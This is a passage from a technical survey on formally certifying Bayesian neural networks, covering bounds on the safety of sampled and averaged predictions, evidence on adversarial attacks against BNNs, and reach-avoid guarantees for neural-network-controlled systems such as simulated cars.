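| MNIST 2 × 256 | 269,000 | 0.001 | 72.0 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| MNIST 2 × 512 | 670,000 | 0.001 | 22.0 | 22.0 | 26.1 |
| MNIST 2 × 1,024 | 1.86 million | 0.001 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
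| MNIST 2 × 50, wider posterior | 42,000 | 0.01 | 58.6 | 67.3 | 71.8 |
| MNIST 2 × 150, wider posterior | 142,000 | 0.001 | 49.8 | 54.9 | 56.4 |
| CIFAR10, convolutional | not given | 0 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 35.6 |

The largest gain is 32.4 percentage points, for the network with one layer of 128 neurons. No row matches the abstract's claim of bounds "up to 40% tighter". In relative terms, the bound for one layer of 512 neurons almost quadrupled. The gains were much smaller for the two-layer networks, where loose output limits may matter more than the shape of the boxes.

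For the six narrow posteriors, all the averages for fixed boxes are multiples of 2 per cent. If each average covers 50 images, as in the paper's tests of ρ, this pattern would be expected if every image had a bound near 0 or 1. An average of 72 per cent would then mean that the proved probability of safety was near 1 for 36 images and near 0 for the other 14, so the average would not describe the BNN's safety on a typical image.

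The CIFAR10 result is narrower than the MNIST ones. Its ε is 0, so the input region is a single unperturbed photograph. The average of 35.6 per cent is therefore a lower bound on how often a sampled network classifies the original photograph correctly, and it doesn't measure robustness to attacks. Only the last three layers are Bayesian, and the five convolutional layers have fixed weights. On one CIFAR10 image, using the gradient with ρ = 0.2 raised the bound from 36.5 to 97.8 per cent, but the average gain over PIE was 8.5 points.

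Batten and colleagues give no absolute run times, but they report that computing the gradients added 3.3 per cent for the smallest of the 2020 networks and 0.2 per cent for the largest. PIE needed at most 13 expansions to reach its best bound on the MNIST networks. Batten and colleagues also checked 50 sampled networks with IBP and found that, for most BNNs, the proportion proved safe was still higher than the bound from the boxes. Since IBP can reject safe networks, at least part of this gap must come from safe weights that the boxes did not cover.

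The largest fully Bayesian network with a non-zero average bound in this comparison has about 670,000 weights. Its average bound was 26.1 per cent, at a perturbation smaller than one grey level of a stored image, and its accuracy was only 82 per cent. No method gave a non-zero bound for the network with 1.86 million weights.

### Extensions from 2026

Kebriaei distinguishes two ways to certify a merged federated model, because they can certify different probabilities. One carries the parties' own safe boxes through the merging step, and the other certifies the merged posterior directly. In his experiments, more accurate models were not always easier to certify, and the preferred way of merging could depend on the architecture.

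*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* uses repeated splitting, which guarantees that the gap between the upper and lower bounds will fall below a tolerance chosen in advance. The box methods for BNNs lack this guarantee. But the paper applies splitting to an ordinary network with uncertain inputs, which may have only a few dimensions. In a BNN, every weight is a dimension, so halving the range of each of 1,000 weights just once would produce 2¹⁰⁰⁰ boxes.

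## Does a guarantee for sampled networks cover their averaged prediction?

A system that uses a BNN often runs many sampled networks on the same input, averages their outputs and acts on the average. P_safe describes a single sampled network, so neither a high nor a low P_safe proves whether the averaged prediction is safe.

### Decision robustness

The way a system turns an average into a decision depends on the loss, the penalty for each possible error. Bayesian decision theory recommends the answer with the lowest expected loss. If every misclassification costs the same, this is the class with the highest average probability. If the cost of a numerical error grows with its square, it is the average output:

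Classification: ŷ(x) = the class i with the largest E[σ_i(f^w(x))]

Regression: ŷ(x) = E[f^w(x)]

Here E is the average over the posterior, and σ_i is the probability that a sampled network assigns to class i. Wicker et al. (2023) define decision robustness as the property that ŷ(x) is acceptable for every x in T. This property either holds or fails, rather than holding with some probability, because the decision already averages over the weights.

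In the running example, f(x) = wx and w has mean 1, so the averaged output at x is x. On T this is at most 1.1, well below the limit of 1.5. The average stays safe even though 3.45 per cent of sampled networks are unsafe, because networks with small weights offset those with large ones.

The difference can be much larger. In the earlier example with 100 inputs, a separate 1 per cent of the posterior failed at each input, so P_safe was 0 even though 99 per cent of the networks were right at each input. If those networks are right by a reasonable margin, the averaged prediction is right at all 100 inputs. To make the averaged prediction wrong, an attacker has to find one input that misleads most of the networks at once.

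### When a few networks spoil the average

Now suppose that w equals 1 with probability 0.99 and 100 with probability 0.01. P_safe is 0.99, but the average weight is 1.99, so the averaged output is at least 1.79 everywhere in T. The 1 per cent of networks with w = 100 therefore make every decision unsafe. A large enough weight would push the average over the limit however small the share of such networks.

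Class probabilities limit this effect because they lie between 0 and 1. Suppose every safe network gives the favoured class a lead of at least g over each rival, everywhere in T. The worst an unsafe network can do is give a rival the full probability, which is a lead of −1. The average lead is then at least

P_safe · g − (1 − P_safe)

This is positive if g is greater than (1 − P_safe)/P_safe. When P_safe is 0.9655, a lead of 3.6 percentage points is enough. Without a minimum lead, the average can still favour the other class. For example, if 99 per cent of the networks in a two-class problem give the favoured class a probability of 0.504 and the rest give it 0, the average is 0.499.

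The protection depends on averaging probabilities instead of raw scores. Suppose one network scores the first of two classes 10 points higher, while three others score the second class 1 point higher. Averaging the scores favours the first class by 1.75 points, but averaging the probabilities favours the second, because the first gets only 0.45.

Without further information, a guarantee for sampled networks covers their averaged prediction only if P_safe is exactly 1. If all sampled networks satisfy the linear inequalities that define S, their average does too.

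### Bounding the average from weight boxes

The weight boxes that give bounds on P_safe can also bound the average, and here no box has to pass a safety check. For each box J_i, IBP or LBP finds a lower limit m_i on the probability that any network in the box gives to class c for any input in T. Wicker and colleagues weight these limits by the posterior probability of each box and assume the worst value, 0, for all weights outside the boxes:

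E[σ_c(f^w(x))] ≥ Σ_i P(J_i) · m_i + 0 · (1 − Σ_i P(J_i))

The upper bound uses upper limits for the boxes and the value 1 for the remaining weights. Suppose the boxes hold 90 per cent of the posterior and every network in them gives the favoured class at least 0.7. The average is then at least 0.63, which proves that the decision is safe. If the boxes hold only 60 per cent, the lower bound is 0.42, which is inconclusive with two classes.

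In regression, the outputs of a Gaussian BNN are unbounded, so the formula gives no finite bound unless the user separately bounds the contribution of the uncovered weights. This is easy in the running example, where weights below 0.2 or above 1.8 add less than 0.0001 to the average. Using one interval from 0.2 to 1.8 gives an upper bound of 1.98, which exceeds the limit of 1.5. Splitting that interval into four equal parts lowers the bound to 1.32, which proves the decision safe.

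Another source of error remains even with smaller boxes, because each box has its own worst input. For example, a BNN could consist of two equally likely networks, f(x) = x and f(x) = −x, with T = [−1, 1]. Their average is 0 for every input, but each network has a minimum of −1, so the bound is −1. The minima occur at opposite ends of T, and an attacker cannot supply both inputs at once.

Wicker and colleagues trained a BNN with 128 hidden neurons for robustness on MNIST. They report lower bounds on the probability of the correct class that stay above 0.5 on average up to ε = 0.075. They also certified the BNN's uncertainty on pictures of clothing, which it had never seen, and report a proof that no change of up to 0.06 to these pictures raises the averaged probability of any digit to 0.4.

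As with several of the bounds on P_safe, the stated settings cannot produce these results, because the five boxes hold almost none of the posterior. This problem does not arise for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, where each box is a single stored network. In horizontal collision avoidance, the gap between the two bounds averaged 0.11 for the BNNs trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, but reached 0.72 for some inputs.

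### Averaging one layer at a time

Adams, Patanè and colleagues (2023), in *BNN-DP*, avoid weight boxes by averaging over the weights of one layer at a time. Their method starts at the output and works backwards:

1. Let V_K(z) be the average final output when the last hidden layer has the values z. Only the weights of the output layer are random in this step.
2. Average over the weights W of the layer before it: V_{k−1}(z) = E[V_k(φ(Wz))], where φ is the activation function and W includes the biases.
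3. Repeat until the input layer. V_0(x) is then the exact averaged prediction for the input x.

This is dynamic programming, which solves a large problem as a sequence of smaller ones. The recursion requires the weights of different layers to be independent, as they are in most Gaussian approximations. The running example has one layer, so a single step gives the exact answer, V_0(x) = x.

With Gaussian weights, the input to each neuron is also Gaussian for a given z. If it has mean μ and standard deviation s, the average output of a ReLU neuron is

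μ · Φ(μ/s) + (s/√(2π)) · exp(−μ²/(2s²))

This function is convex, so a plane that touches it from below is a lower bound, and the algorithm finds another plane that lies above it. In deeper networks, the functions V_k are more complicated, so the algorithm divides the possible values of each hidden layer into regions and bounds V_k between two linear functions in each region. One region extends to infinity, but its contribution to the average is finite because the tails of a Gaussian shrink faster than a linear function grows, so the proof covers the whole Gaussian posterior. In classification, the last step divides the possible scores into regions and weights the lowest and highest class probability in each region by the probability of that region.

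A two-layer network shows the advantage over a single weight box. Let f(x) = w₂ · ReLU(w₁x), where both weights have mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2. At x = 1.1, the averaged output is almost exactly 1.1. A box that extends three standard deviations from each mean includes the network with both weights at their upper limit of 1.6, which outputs 2.82.

### The Lagrangian method

Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021), in *Make Sure You're Unsure*, had already bounded the average in a different way. Their method finds an upper bound on the worst violation, such as the largest average lead that a rival class can gain anywhere in T. This is difficult because the distribution of each layer's values depends on the layer before. The method drops these links to treat each layer separately, and adds a penalty for breaking them. Any choice of penalty gives a valid upper bound, so the algorithm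 searches for one that makes the bound as low as possible.

Take the network f(x) = w₂w₁x with x between 0.9 and 1.1. Let both weights have mean 1 and lie between 0.4 and 1.6. The hidden value h = w₁x can then be anything from 0.36 to 1.76. With a penalty of θh, the upper bound on the averaged output is

max over h of (h − θh) + max over x of θx

With θ = 0, the bound is 1.76, as if w₁ always took its highest value. With θ = 1, the first term is zero and the bound is 1.1, which is exact.

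If the weights were unbounded, h could be any number, and the first term would be infinite for every θ except 1. The method therefore requires distributions with bounded support, where values outside some finite range have probability zero. Gaussian posteriors have unbounded support, so Berrada and colleagues truncate them at three standard deviations from each weight's mean.

They also prove that the best possible penalty functions make the bound exact. For an averaged output, these functions satisfy the same recursion as V_k in the dynamic programme, so the two methods approximate the same functions. Berrada and colleagues use linear penalties in their BNN experiments, while Adams and colleagues use piecewise-linear upper and lower bounds.

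Berrada and colleagues applied their method to 500 test images and the MNIST networks that Wicker and colleagues had trained in 2020. The table gives the percentage of images for which they certified a correct averaged prediction under the truncated posterior:

| Hidden layers × neurons | ε | LBP alone | Lagrangian method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 128 | 0.025 | 67.0 | 77.2 |
| 1 × 256 | 0.025 | 66.2 | 76.4 |
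| 1 × 512 | 0.025 | 60.2 | 74.6 |
| 2 × 256 | 0.001 | 57.0 | 70.0 |
| 2 × 512 | 0.001 | 79.6 | 87.4 |
| 2 × 1,024 | 0.001 | 39.4 | 42.4 |

The improvement took almost nine minutes of compute time on top of the 17 seconds for LBP. For the largest network, Batten and colleagues could not prove any average P_safe above zero, whereas here 42.4 per cent of the images are certified. Most of that difference comes from truncation, since LBP, which bounds all the networks in the truncated range, certifies 39.4 per cent on its own.

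The same method can certify how well a network detects unfamiliar images by assigning them low confidence. The usual score is the probability that a random familiar image receives higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one, so guessing scores 50 per cent. For a large dropout network trained on CIFAR10, Berrada and colleagues proved a score of at least 29.5 per cent under small perturbations, while attacks reduced the measured score to 67.4 per cent. The true worst-case score lies between these values. Because the proven bound is below 50 per cent, the proof alone does not show that the network does better than guessing.

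### Comparing the two methods

Adams and colleagues compared the methods on five datasets. In the regression tasks, they measured the gap between the upper and lower bounds on the averaged output, so smaller numbers are better. In classification, they measured the largest ε for which they could prove that the decision stays the same, so larger numbers are better. They tried the Lagrangian method with posteriors cut off at five and at three standard deviations (SD). These are some of the results, averaged over 100 test points:

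| Dataset and network | Measure | BNN-DP | Lagrangian, 5 SD | Lagrangian, 3 SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy sine, 1 × 512 | Gap | 0.039 | 6.4 | 2.5 |
| Robot arm, 2 × 64 | Gap | 0.070 | 31.3 | 10.8 |
| MNIST, 1 × 512 | Largest ε | 0.0131 | 0.0070 | 0.0073 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 1 × 512 | Largest ε | 0.0092 | 0.0044 | 0.0048 |
| Fashion-MNIST, two convolutional layers | Largest ε | 0.00061 | 0.00109 | 0.00117 |
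| CIFAR10, three convolutional layers | Largest ε | 0.00011 | 0.00019 | 0.00021 |

BNN-DP gave tighter results for every fully connected network, but its regression bounds still got looser as the networks got deeper. For a robot-arm network with three layers of 256 neurons, its gap was 69.5, too wide to be useful, while the Lagrangian gap was in the millions.

For the convolutional networks, the Lagrangian method certified a larger ε but took more than 80 times as long. Its certificates apply only to the truncated posterior. Adams and colleagues calculate that truncating at three standard deviations keeps only 0.1 per cent of the posterior for a network with two layers of 48 neurons, and even less for larger networks. The truncated BNN may still make almost the same averaged predictions as the original, but the certificate does not prove this. The certificate would apply in full to a system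 that draws its weights from the truncated posterior.

The certified perturbations vary greatly in size. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.0131 allows changes of about three steps on the usual 0–255 scale. The perturbations certified on CIFAR10 are less than a tenth of one step.

### Do the gradients cancel out?

Some researchers have argued that averaging itself protects BNNs from attack. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022) proves that averaging removes the gradients many attacks rely on, but only for an idealised BNN.

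Suppose that all the data lie on a line through the plane. Training determines the outputs on the line but leaves open how they change away from it. One network may rise in a direction perpendicular to the line while another falls equally steeply, and both fit the data equally well. If they are equally probable, their slopes cancel in the average. The theorem establishes this cancellation at every point of the data space, under these assumptions:

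- The network is infinitely wide, and its weights have independent Gaussian priors.
- The average is over the exact posterior.
- The data lie in a linear subspace, such as a line or plane through the origin.

An infinitely wide BNN behaves like a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose average has a known formula. This average is a weighted sum of terms K(x, x_i), where the x_i are training inputs and K measures the similarity of two inputs. In the standard case, K depends only on the dot products x·x, x·x_i and x_i·x_i, so its gradient with respect to x is a combination of x and x_i. Both lie in the subspace containing the data, so the gradient has no component perpendicular to that subspace. The gradient of the loss along the subspace is also zero if the BNN fits the true function perfectly there.

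Even if a trained network met all these assumptions, the theorem would not be a robustness certificate. A zero gradient describes a function only very close to a point. The function f(x) = 1 + 100(x − 1)² has zero slope at x = 1, but its output at x = 1.1 is 2, above the limit of 1.5 in the running example. The theorem also concerns only the average gradient. Individual networks generally have non-zero gradients, so an average over a finite sample still has a small gradient. Bortolussi and colleagues point out that an attack that uses only the sign of the gradient can succeed however small the gradient is.

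Real networks do not meet the assumptions, so the practical evidence comes from attacks. Bortolussi and colleagues attacked networks that had 512 hidden neurons, using 50 posterior samples to compute the gradients. With ε = 0.1 on MNIST, a multi-step attack failed on 86 per cent of the images for HMC, 51 per cent for variational inference and 33 per cent for an ordinary network. On unchanged images, the HMC network was 91 per cent accurate and the ordinary one was 98 per cent accurate.

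Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) dispute such findings in *Attacking Bayes*. They examined the code behind several earlier studies, including this one, and attribute the apparent robustness to implementation errors. After correcting these, they found no evidence that BNNs are inherently robust. They then trained BNNs with HMC, dropout and two forms of variational inference on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR10. Simple multi-step attacks defeated the averaged prediction for every method.

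To construct their attack, Bortolussi and colleagues average the gradients of the individual networks' losses. Feng and colleagues recommend using the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss instead, noting that averaging the individual gradients gives a weaker attack for the usual convex losses. Since a failed attack proves little, the successful attacks by Feng and colleagues are stronger evidence than the earlier failures.

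Uncertainty was not a reliable warning either. A system can refuse to answer when the averaged prediction is too uncertain, but Feng and colleagues found that this failed to filter out adversarial images, even when the attack was not designed to lower the uncertainty. Other attacks made BNNs reject ordinary images as unfamiliar.

The certificates cover much smaller changes than these attacks used, so the attacks do not contradict them. The largest average ε that Adams and colleagues certified on MNIST was 0.015, compared with 0.1 in the earlier attack experiments.

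### From the exact average to 30 samples

BNN-DP and the Lagrangian method bound the exact average over a distribution, but a deployed system might average only 30 sampled networks. In the running example, this makes no practical difference because the average of 30 weights has a standard deviation of 0.037 and exceeds 1.364 with a probability of about 10⁻²³.

Suppose instead that the posterior includes a rare extreme weight, so that w equals 1 with probability 0.99 and 20 with probability 0.01. The exact average is 1.19x, which is at most 1.31 on T and therefore safe. But a sample of 30 includes at least one extreme weight with probability 0.26, and just one raises the averaged output at x = 1.1 to 1.80. About a quarter of systems that average 30 samples would be unsafe, even with a valid certificate for the exact average.

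In classification with a fixed input, Hoeffding's inequality gives a probability of at most exp(−2nt²) that the average of a class's probability over n sampled networks falls short of the exact average by t or more. Suppose there are two classes and the certified average for the favoured class is 0.63. The decision can change only if the sample average falls short by at least 0.13, which has probability at most 0.36 for 30 networks and 0.001 for 205.

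This calculation is enough if the system draws new networks for each decision and the attacker must choose the input before the draw. If the system keeps the same 30 networks, an attacker who knows them can look for an input at which their average is wrong. A limit that holds for each input separately does not rule out such an input in T.

However, a fixed set of 30 networks is equivalent to one larger network with fixed weights, so a deterministic verifier can check the average directly. Adams and colleagues note that their approach also extends to finite averages by combining linear bounds for the separate networks. The combined bounds account for the fact that all the networks receive the same input. For example, with the two networks f(x) = x and g(x) = −x and inputs between −1 and 1, the linear bounds cancel and give the exact average of 0, whereas averaging the separate minima gives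 a lower bound of −1.

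## What can be guaranteed when the network controls a system over time?

The guarantees described so far apply to one prediction at a time. In closed-loop control, each output of the network changes its next input. For example, a steering command moves the car, so the camera takes its next image from a new position. Safety therefore depends on the whole trajectory, the sequence of states the system passes through.

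### Why a bound for one prediction is not enough

The one-weight network becomes a closed loop if its output is also its next input, so that x_{k+1} = w·x_k. Suppose that the system starts at 1, that states above 1.5 are unsafe, and that w again has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2. The first step is safe with probability 0.994. If the system draws a new weight at each step, the first two steps are both safe with probability 0.947. This is lower than 0.994² = 0.988 because the second step may start closer to the limit. After a first weight of 1.3, for example, the state is 1.3, and any second weight above 1.154 leads to an unsafe state. If the system keeps the first weight, the probability for two steps is only 0.869, because a weight that raises the state once will raise it again.

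A bound for a whole input region T can also fail to cover the next step. If T = [0.9, 1.1] and the limit is 1.5, an output of 1.4 is safe but lies outside T, so the bound does not apply when that output becomes the next input. A one-step bound carries over to later steps only if every safe output also lies in T.

A low average prediction error over one step cannot establish safety, because each prediction becomes the input to the next. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) makes this point in its survey of learned models that predict how an environment will change.

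### How safety decays with the number of steps

Let R be a set of safe states that includes the starting state. Call a network safe if it moves every state in R to a state in R, and let p be the probability that a sampled network is unsafe. If the system draws new weights at each step, the networks drawn over k steps are all safe with probability (1 − p)^k. This is a lower bound on the probability that the trajectory stays in R for k steps, because an unsafe network may still move the current state to a state in R. The bound is exact if every unsafe network moves every state in R outside R.

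If the system draws its weights once and keeps them, the trajectory stays in R with probability at least 1 − p, however long it runs. The table compares the two cases at ten decisions per second.

| Unsafe networks | New weights, 100 seconds | New weights, 1 hour | New weights, 1,000 hours | One draw, any duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.368 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | practically 0 | 0.999 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.999 | 0.965 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.999999 |
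| 1 in 1 billion | 0.999999 | 0.99996 | 0.965 | 0.999999999 |

These bounds can be far below the true probability. In the one-weight loop, if R is all states from 0 to 1.5, only weights between 0 and 1 keep every state in R inside R, so p is 0.5. With new weights drawn at each step, the bound for two steps is 0.25, although the true probability is 0.947. With one draw, the bound is 0.5 for any duration, and the true probability falls towards it, from 0.994 after one step to 0.582 after ten, because any weight above 1 eventually pushes the state over the limit.

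### Estimating the probability of a safe drive

Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, applied sampling to whole drives. Their controllers are end-to-end, which means that a single BNN turns a camera image into a steering angle, without separate modules for finding lanes or obstacles. They estimate the probability of a safe path:

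P_path = Prob(x_k is in X for every k from 0 to N)

Here x_k is the state of the whole scene at step k, including the car and any other vehicles, X is the set of safe states, and N is the number of steps in the horizon. Michelmore and colleagues call this quantity probabilistic safety, but it differs from P_safe because the randomness comes from traffic, weather and sensor noise rather than from a draw of weights. Their controller always picks the steering angle that is most likely under the BNN, so its action for a given image is fixed.

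To estimate P_path, they simulate many drives and record whether the car stayed in X throughout each one. By the Chernoff bound, estimating P_path to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence requires 738 drives, however many steps each drive has. The drives must be independent of each other, but the steps within a drive need not be, because each drive counts as a single yes-or-no result.

P_path describes a scenario before deployment. A second measure, real-time decision confidence, describes a single decision on the road:

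confidence = Prob(|f^w(o) − π(o)| ≤ ε)

The confidence in a controller's decision is the probability that a sampled network's steering angle for the camera image o lies within ε of the angle π(o) that the controller chose. Michelmore and colleagues give the example of an obstacle in the middle of the road. Half of the networks may steer left around it and half right, so a controller that averages their angles drives straight at it. Few networks produce an angle close to that average, so the confidence is low.

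A decision made with high confidence can still be wrong, because all the networks may predict the same wrong angle. At ten images per second, 95 per cent confidence in each estimate also allows one misleading estimate every two seconds on average.

### Results from the CARLA simulator

Michelmore and colleagues tested their controllers in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The BNNs received greyscale images of 64 by 48 pixels, and only their last few layers were Bayesian. All the training data came from one weather setting, "clear noon". They report an error of 0.05 for their results but do not state a confidence level.

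In the first experiment, the car started 40 metres from an obstacle. Michelmore and colleagues let it drive without a warning system, observed how its uncertainty rose on the approach, and used these runs to set thresholds for a warning system. If the decision confidence fell below 0.7, the car slowed down and alerted the operator. If it fell below 0.6, the car braked and asked the operator to take over. The car also slowed down when the confidence was high enough but the sampled networks disagreed strongly, as measured by mutual information.

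In unfamiliar conditions, the warnings raised the car's probability of safety from 0.00 to 0.90. In the training conditions, the probability was 1.00, and the car never prompted the operator to take over.

The improvement shows that uncertainty can be a useful signal to stop. A car that brakes in time also counts as safe, so the improvement doesn't show that the BNN had learned to drive around the obstacle in the new conditions. The thresholds came from earlier runs in a similar situation, so the 0.90 is only weak evidence of how the car would do with a different obstacle or road.

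The second experiment tested a turn at a roundabout in several kinds of weather. HMC had an estimated safety of 0.766, and its widely varying decisions took the car over the safety boundary more often. Variational inference reached 0.91, and most of its failures came from drifting into the centre lane. Dropout was the only method with a perfect score in the training weather. Its overall safety was 0.87 without rain and 0.58 when the test included rain.

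The fall to 0.58 depends on the share of drives that took place in rain. Rain must have made up at least a third of the drives to lower the total from 0.87 to 0.58, even if every rainy drive failed. If only 10 per cent had been rainy, the result would have been at least 0.78. The mix of weather can therefore change the estimate by far more than 0.05. The error bound covers only random variation in sampling from the chosen mix, and no number of simulations would reveal a failure in conditions that the mix leaves out.

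The simulator limits the guarantee in the same way. If real rain affects the camera differently from simulated rain, the error of 0.05 does not account for the difference. Recorded drives cannot easily replace the simulator because, as Michelmore and colleagues point out, each image depends on all the decisions before it, so images recorded with another controller may show situations that the tested controller would rarely reach.

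They recommend using low scores to decide which training data to collect next. They also expect that dropout would score perfectly if retrained in all weather conditions, but did not test this. Even a score of 0.91 is modest for a single turn, since a car would get through ten such roundabouts safely with a probability of only 0.39, assuming the outcomes are independent.

### Proving a bound backwards from the goal

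Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2021), in *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks*, prove a lower bound for trajectories instead of estimating their safety. Here the BNN does not choose the actions. It predicts how the system responds to them, while a separate controller picks an action u_k for each state x_k:

x_{k+1} = f^w(x_k, u_k) + noise

Wicker and colleagues bound the reach-avoid probability, the chance that the system reaches a goal region G within N steps and passes only through safe states on the way. Let P_k(x) be this probability for a system that is in state x at step k, and let S be the set of safe states outside the goal. The calculation starts at the last step and works backwards:

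P_N(x) = 1 if x is in G, and 0 otherwise

P_k(x) = 1 if x is in G, E[P_{k+1}(next state)] if x is in S, and 0 otherwise

For a safe state, the chance of success is thus the average chance of success one step later. This average has no closed form for a BNN, so the algorithm divides the states into small cells and calculates a lower bound L_k(q) for each cell q:

1. Set the bound to 1 for all cells in the goal. At the last step, set it to 0 for all other cells.
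2. Go back one step. For each safe cell, choose a target value v, such as the highest bound among nearby cells at the next step.
3. Draw weight boxes as in the 2020 method. For each box, use bound propagation to enclose every state that the system could reach from anywhere in the cell, including an allowance for noise.
4. Keep the box if all the cells it could reach have a bound of at least v.
5. Set L_k(q) = v · ηⁿ · P(kept boxes), and return to step 2 until k = 0.

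In the last formula, n is the number of state variables, and η is the probability that the noise in one variable stays within the allowance. Wicker and colleagues set η to 0.99.

### A two-step example

Suppose for now that there is no noise. Cell A lies next to the goal, and cell B lies next to A. One step before the end, weights with a total probability of 0.95 provably move every state in A into the goal, so the bound for A is 0.95. Two steps before the end, weights with a total probability of 0.95 provably move every state in B into A. The bound for B is therefore

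0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025

The result is lower if the system might land in a worse cell. Suppose that only 80 per cent of the posterior provably leads from B to A. Another 15 per cent leads either to A or to a cell C with a bound of 0.4, and has to be counted as leading to C. With a single target value of 0.95, the bound is 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. The general version of the algorithm uses several target values, which adds 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.06 and raises the bound to 0.82.

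Noise multiplies the bound by ηⁿ at every step, which is 0.99⁴ = 0.961 with four state variables. For a state that needs 50 steps to reach the goal, the bound cannot exceed 0.13, even if the BNN's predictions are perfect. Raising η to 0.9999 increases this limit to 0.98, but the noise allowance grows from 2.6 to 3.9 standard deviations, so each box can reach more cells.

### Experiments with the backward method

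Wicker and colleagues tested the method on simulated vehicles, including a sliding puck, a car that steers between triangular obstacles, and a hovercraft. They also retrained the controllers to raise the proved bound. The table compares the average bound with the share of simulated trajectories that succeeded, for starting states close to the goal.

| System | Original: simulated | Original: proved | Retrained: simulated | Retrained: proved |
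|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puck | 0.738 | 0.444 | 0.986 | 0.960 |
| Car | 1.00 | 0.786 | 1.00 | 0.855 |
| Hovercraft | 1.00 | 0.668 | 1.00 | 0.971 |

Retraining narrowed the gap in all three cases and also improved the simulated performance for the puck. Each simulated value comes from 100 trajectories, so its error could be as large as 0.14 at 95 per cent confidence. The simulations follow the BNN's own predictions, so both kinds of figure describe the learned model, and a flaw in that model would affect them equally.

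The proven lower bounds on the probability of reaching the goal safely were looser further from the goal. For the puck, the bound was 0 directly behind an obstacle, although simulated trajectories from there reached the goal safely.

The number of cells is the main obstacle to larger systems. With 20 intervals per variable, four variables give 160,000 cells and eight give 25.6 billion. The largest system in the experiments was a car robot with 23 state variables, for which Wicker and colleagues certified only a single step.

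In a follow-up, *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023), Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues searched directly for the action with the highest proved bound in each cell. On three obstacle courses, this raised the average bound from about 0.2 to between 0.60 and 0.79. Certifying a BNN with one hidden layer of 50 neurons over 50 steps took six hours on 90 processor cores.

Some of these bounds do not fit the stated noise setting. The hovercraft has five state variables, so with η = 0.99 no state outside the goal can have a bound above 0.951, yet the reported average is 0.971. On the first obstacle course of the follow-up, 80.8 per cent of the states were certified with a bound above 0, and the average bound over all states was 0.789. The certified states therefore had an average bound of 0.976, although with four variables the maximum for a state outside the goal is 0.961.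 Either at least 40 per cent of the certified states were already in the goal, or the software treated the noise differently from the formula.

The follow-up also shows that a higher bound need not mean a safer system. With the original controller, the average bound was 0.399 for variational inference and 0.212 for HMC. Predictions from the variational inference model were five to ten times less uncertain, which makes the model easier to certify even if the low uncertainty is unjustified. In simulation, the two controllers performed similarly, with success rates of 0.832 and 0.789.

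The bounds were lower for deeper networks, averaging 0.811 with one hidden layer of 12 neurons and 0.621 with three. Drawing more weight samples raised the three-layer average to 0.867 but took 1.5 times as much computing time. Much of the loss therefore came from weights that the first set of boxes had missed.

### Does the model change at every step?

The backward calculation multiplies probabilities because it assumes that the BNN draws new weights at every step. Wicker and colleagues state this assumption and note that it is common. PETS, a planner that *Towards Safe World Models* calls canonical, does something similar with an ensemble, a small collection of separately trained networks. It simulates many possible futures and randomly reassigns them to different networks at each step (*Mind the Uncertainty*, 2023).

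This assumption fits a controller that draws new weights for every action, but it fits less well when the BNN models a physical system. A car's unknown tyre grip, for example, may be high or low, but it does not usually change at random ten times a second. If the spread of the weights represents uncertainty about a fixed law, drawing the weights once for the whole trajectory describes the system better.

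A bound based on new draws can then be too high. In the two-step example, multiplying the probabilities gives 0.9025, but if the same weights apply at both steps and a different 5 per cent of them fail each time, the true probability is only 0.90. The difference grows with the horizon. After 20 steps, multiplying gives 0.358, but the true probability could be 0 if a different 5 per cent of the weights fail at each step. Adding up the failure probabilities instead gives a bound of 1 − kp, where k is the number of steps and p is the failure probability at each step. This bound is valid whether the weights are redrawn at each step or kept, but it soon reaches 0.

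### Related methods

Several later methods propagate uncertainty over many steps, though not always for BNNs. *Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti, 2022) also divides the states into cells, but its networks have fixed weights and added noise. For each pair of cells, the method bounds the probability of moving from one to the other. It gave useful guarantees for networks with up to five hidden layers and hundreds of neurons per layer, much larger than the BNNs in the reach-avoid experiments. Because the weights are fixed, the method doesn't have to cover a high-dimensional posterior with boxes.

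*Formal Uncertainty Propagation for Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Additive Noise* (2025) works forwards instead. It approximates the distribution of states at each step with a mixture of Gaussians and bounds the error in Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. *Stochastic Nonlinear Model Predictive Control with Gaussian Mixture Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) extends the method to controllers that plan ahead.

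If the Wasserstein distance between the true and approximate state distributions is at most W, the true probability of an unsafe state is at most the approximate probability of being within a margin r of an unsafe state, plus W/r. With W = 0.001 and r = 0.1, the added term is 0.01. The margin is needed because a tiny shift, which adds little to the Wasserstein distance, can carry a state across the safety limit.

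Some newer controllers use BNNs without proving that the whole trajectory is safe. In *BC-MPPI* (2025), a BNN estimates the probability that a candidate trajectory satisfies each safety constraint, and the planner multiplies these probabilities to weight the candidates. This reduced collisions in the paper's experiments, but the product is not a lower bound on the probability that all the constraints hold. For example, if two constraints each hold with probability 0.9, the product is 0.81, but the probability that both hold can be as low as 0.8.

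For camera-driven control, *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) assumes the laws of motion are known and trains an image generator to replace the camera. The paper seeks a guarantee for all starting states, which a set of simulated drives cannot provide. The result still depends on how closely the generated images resemble real ones, just as the CARLA results depend on the simulator.

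### Why simulation cannot cover unlimited time

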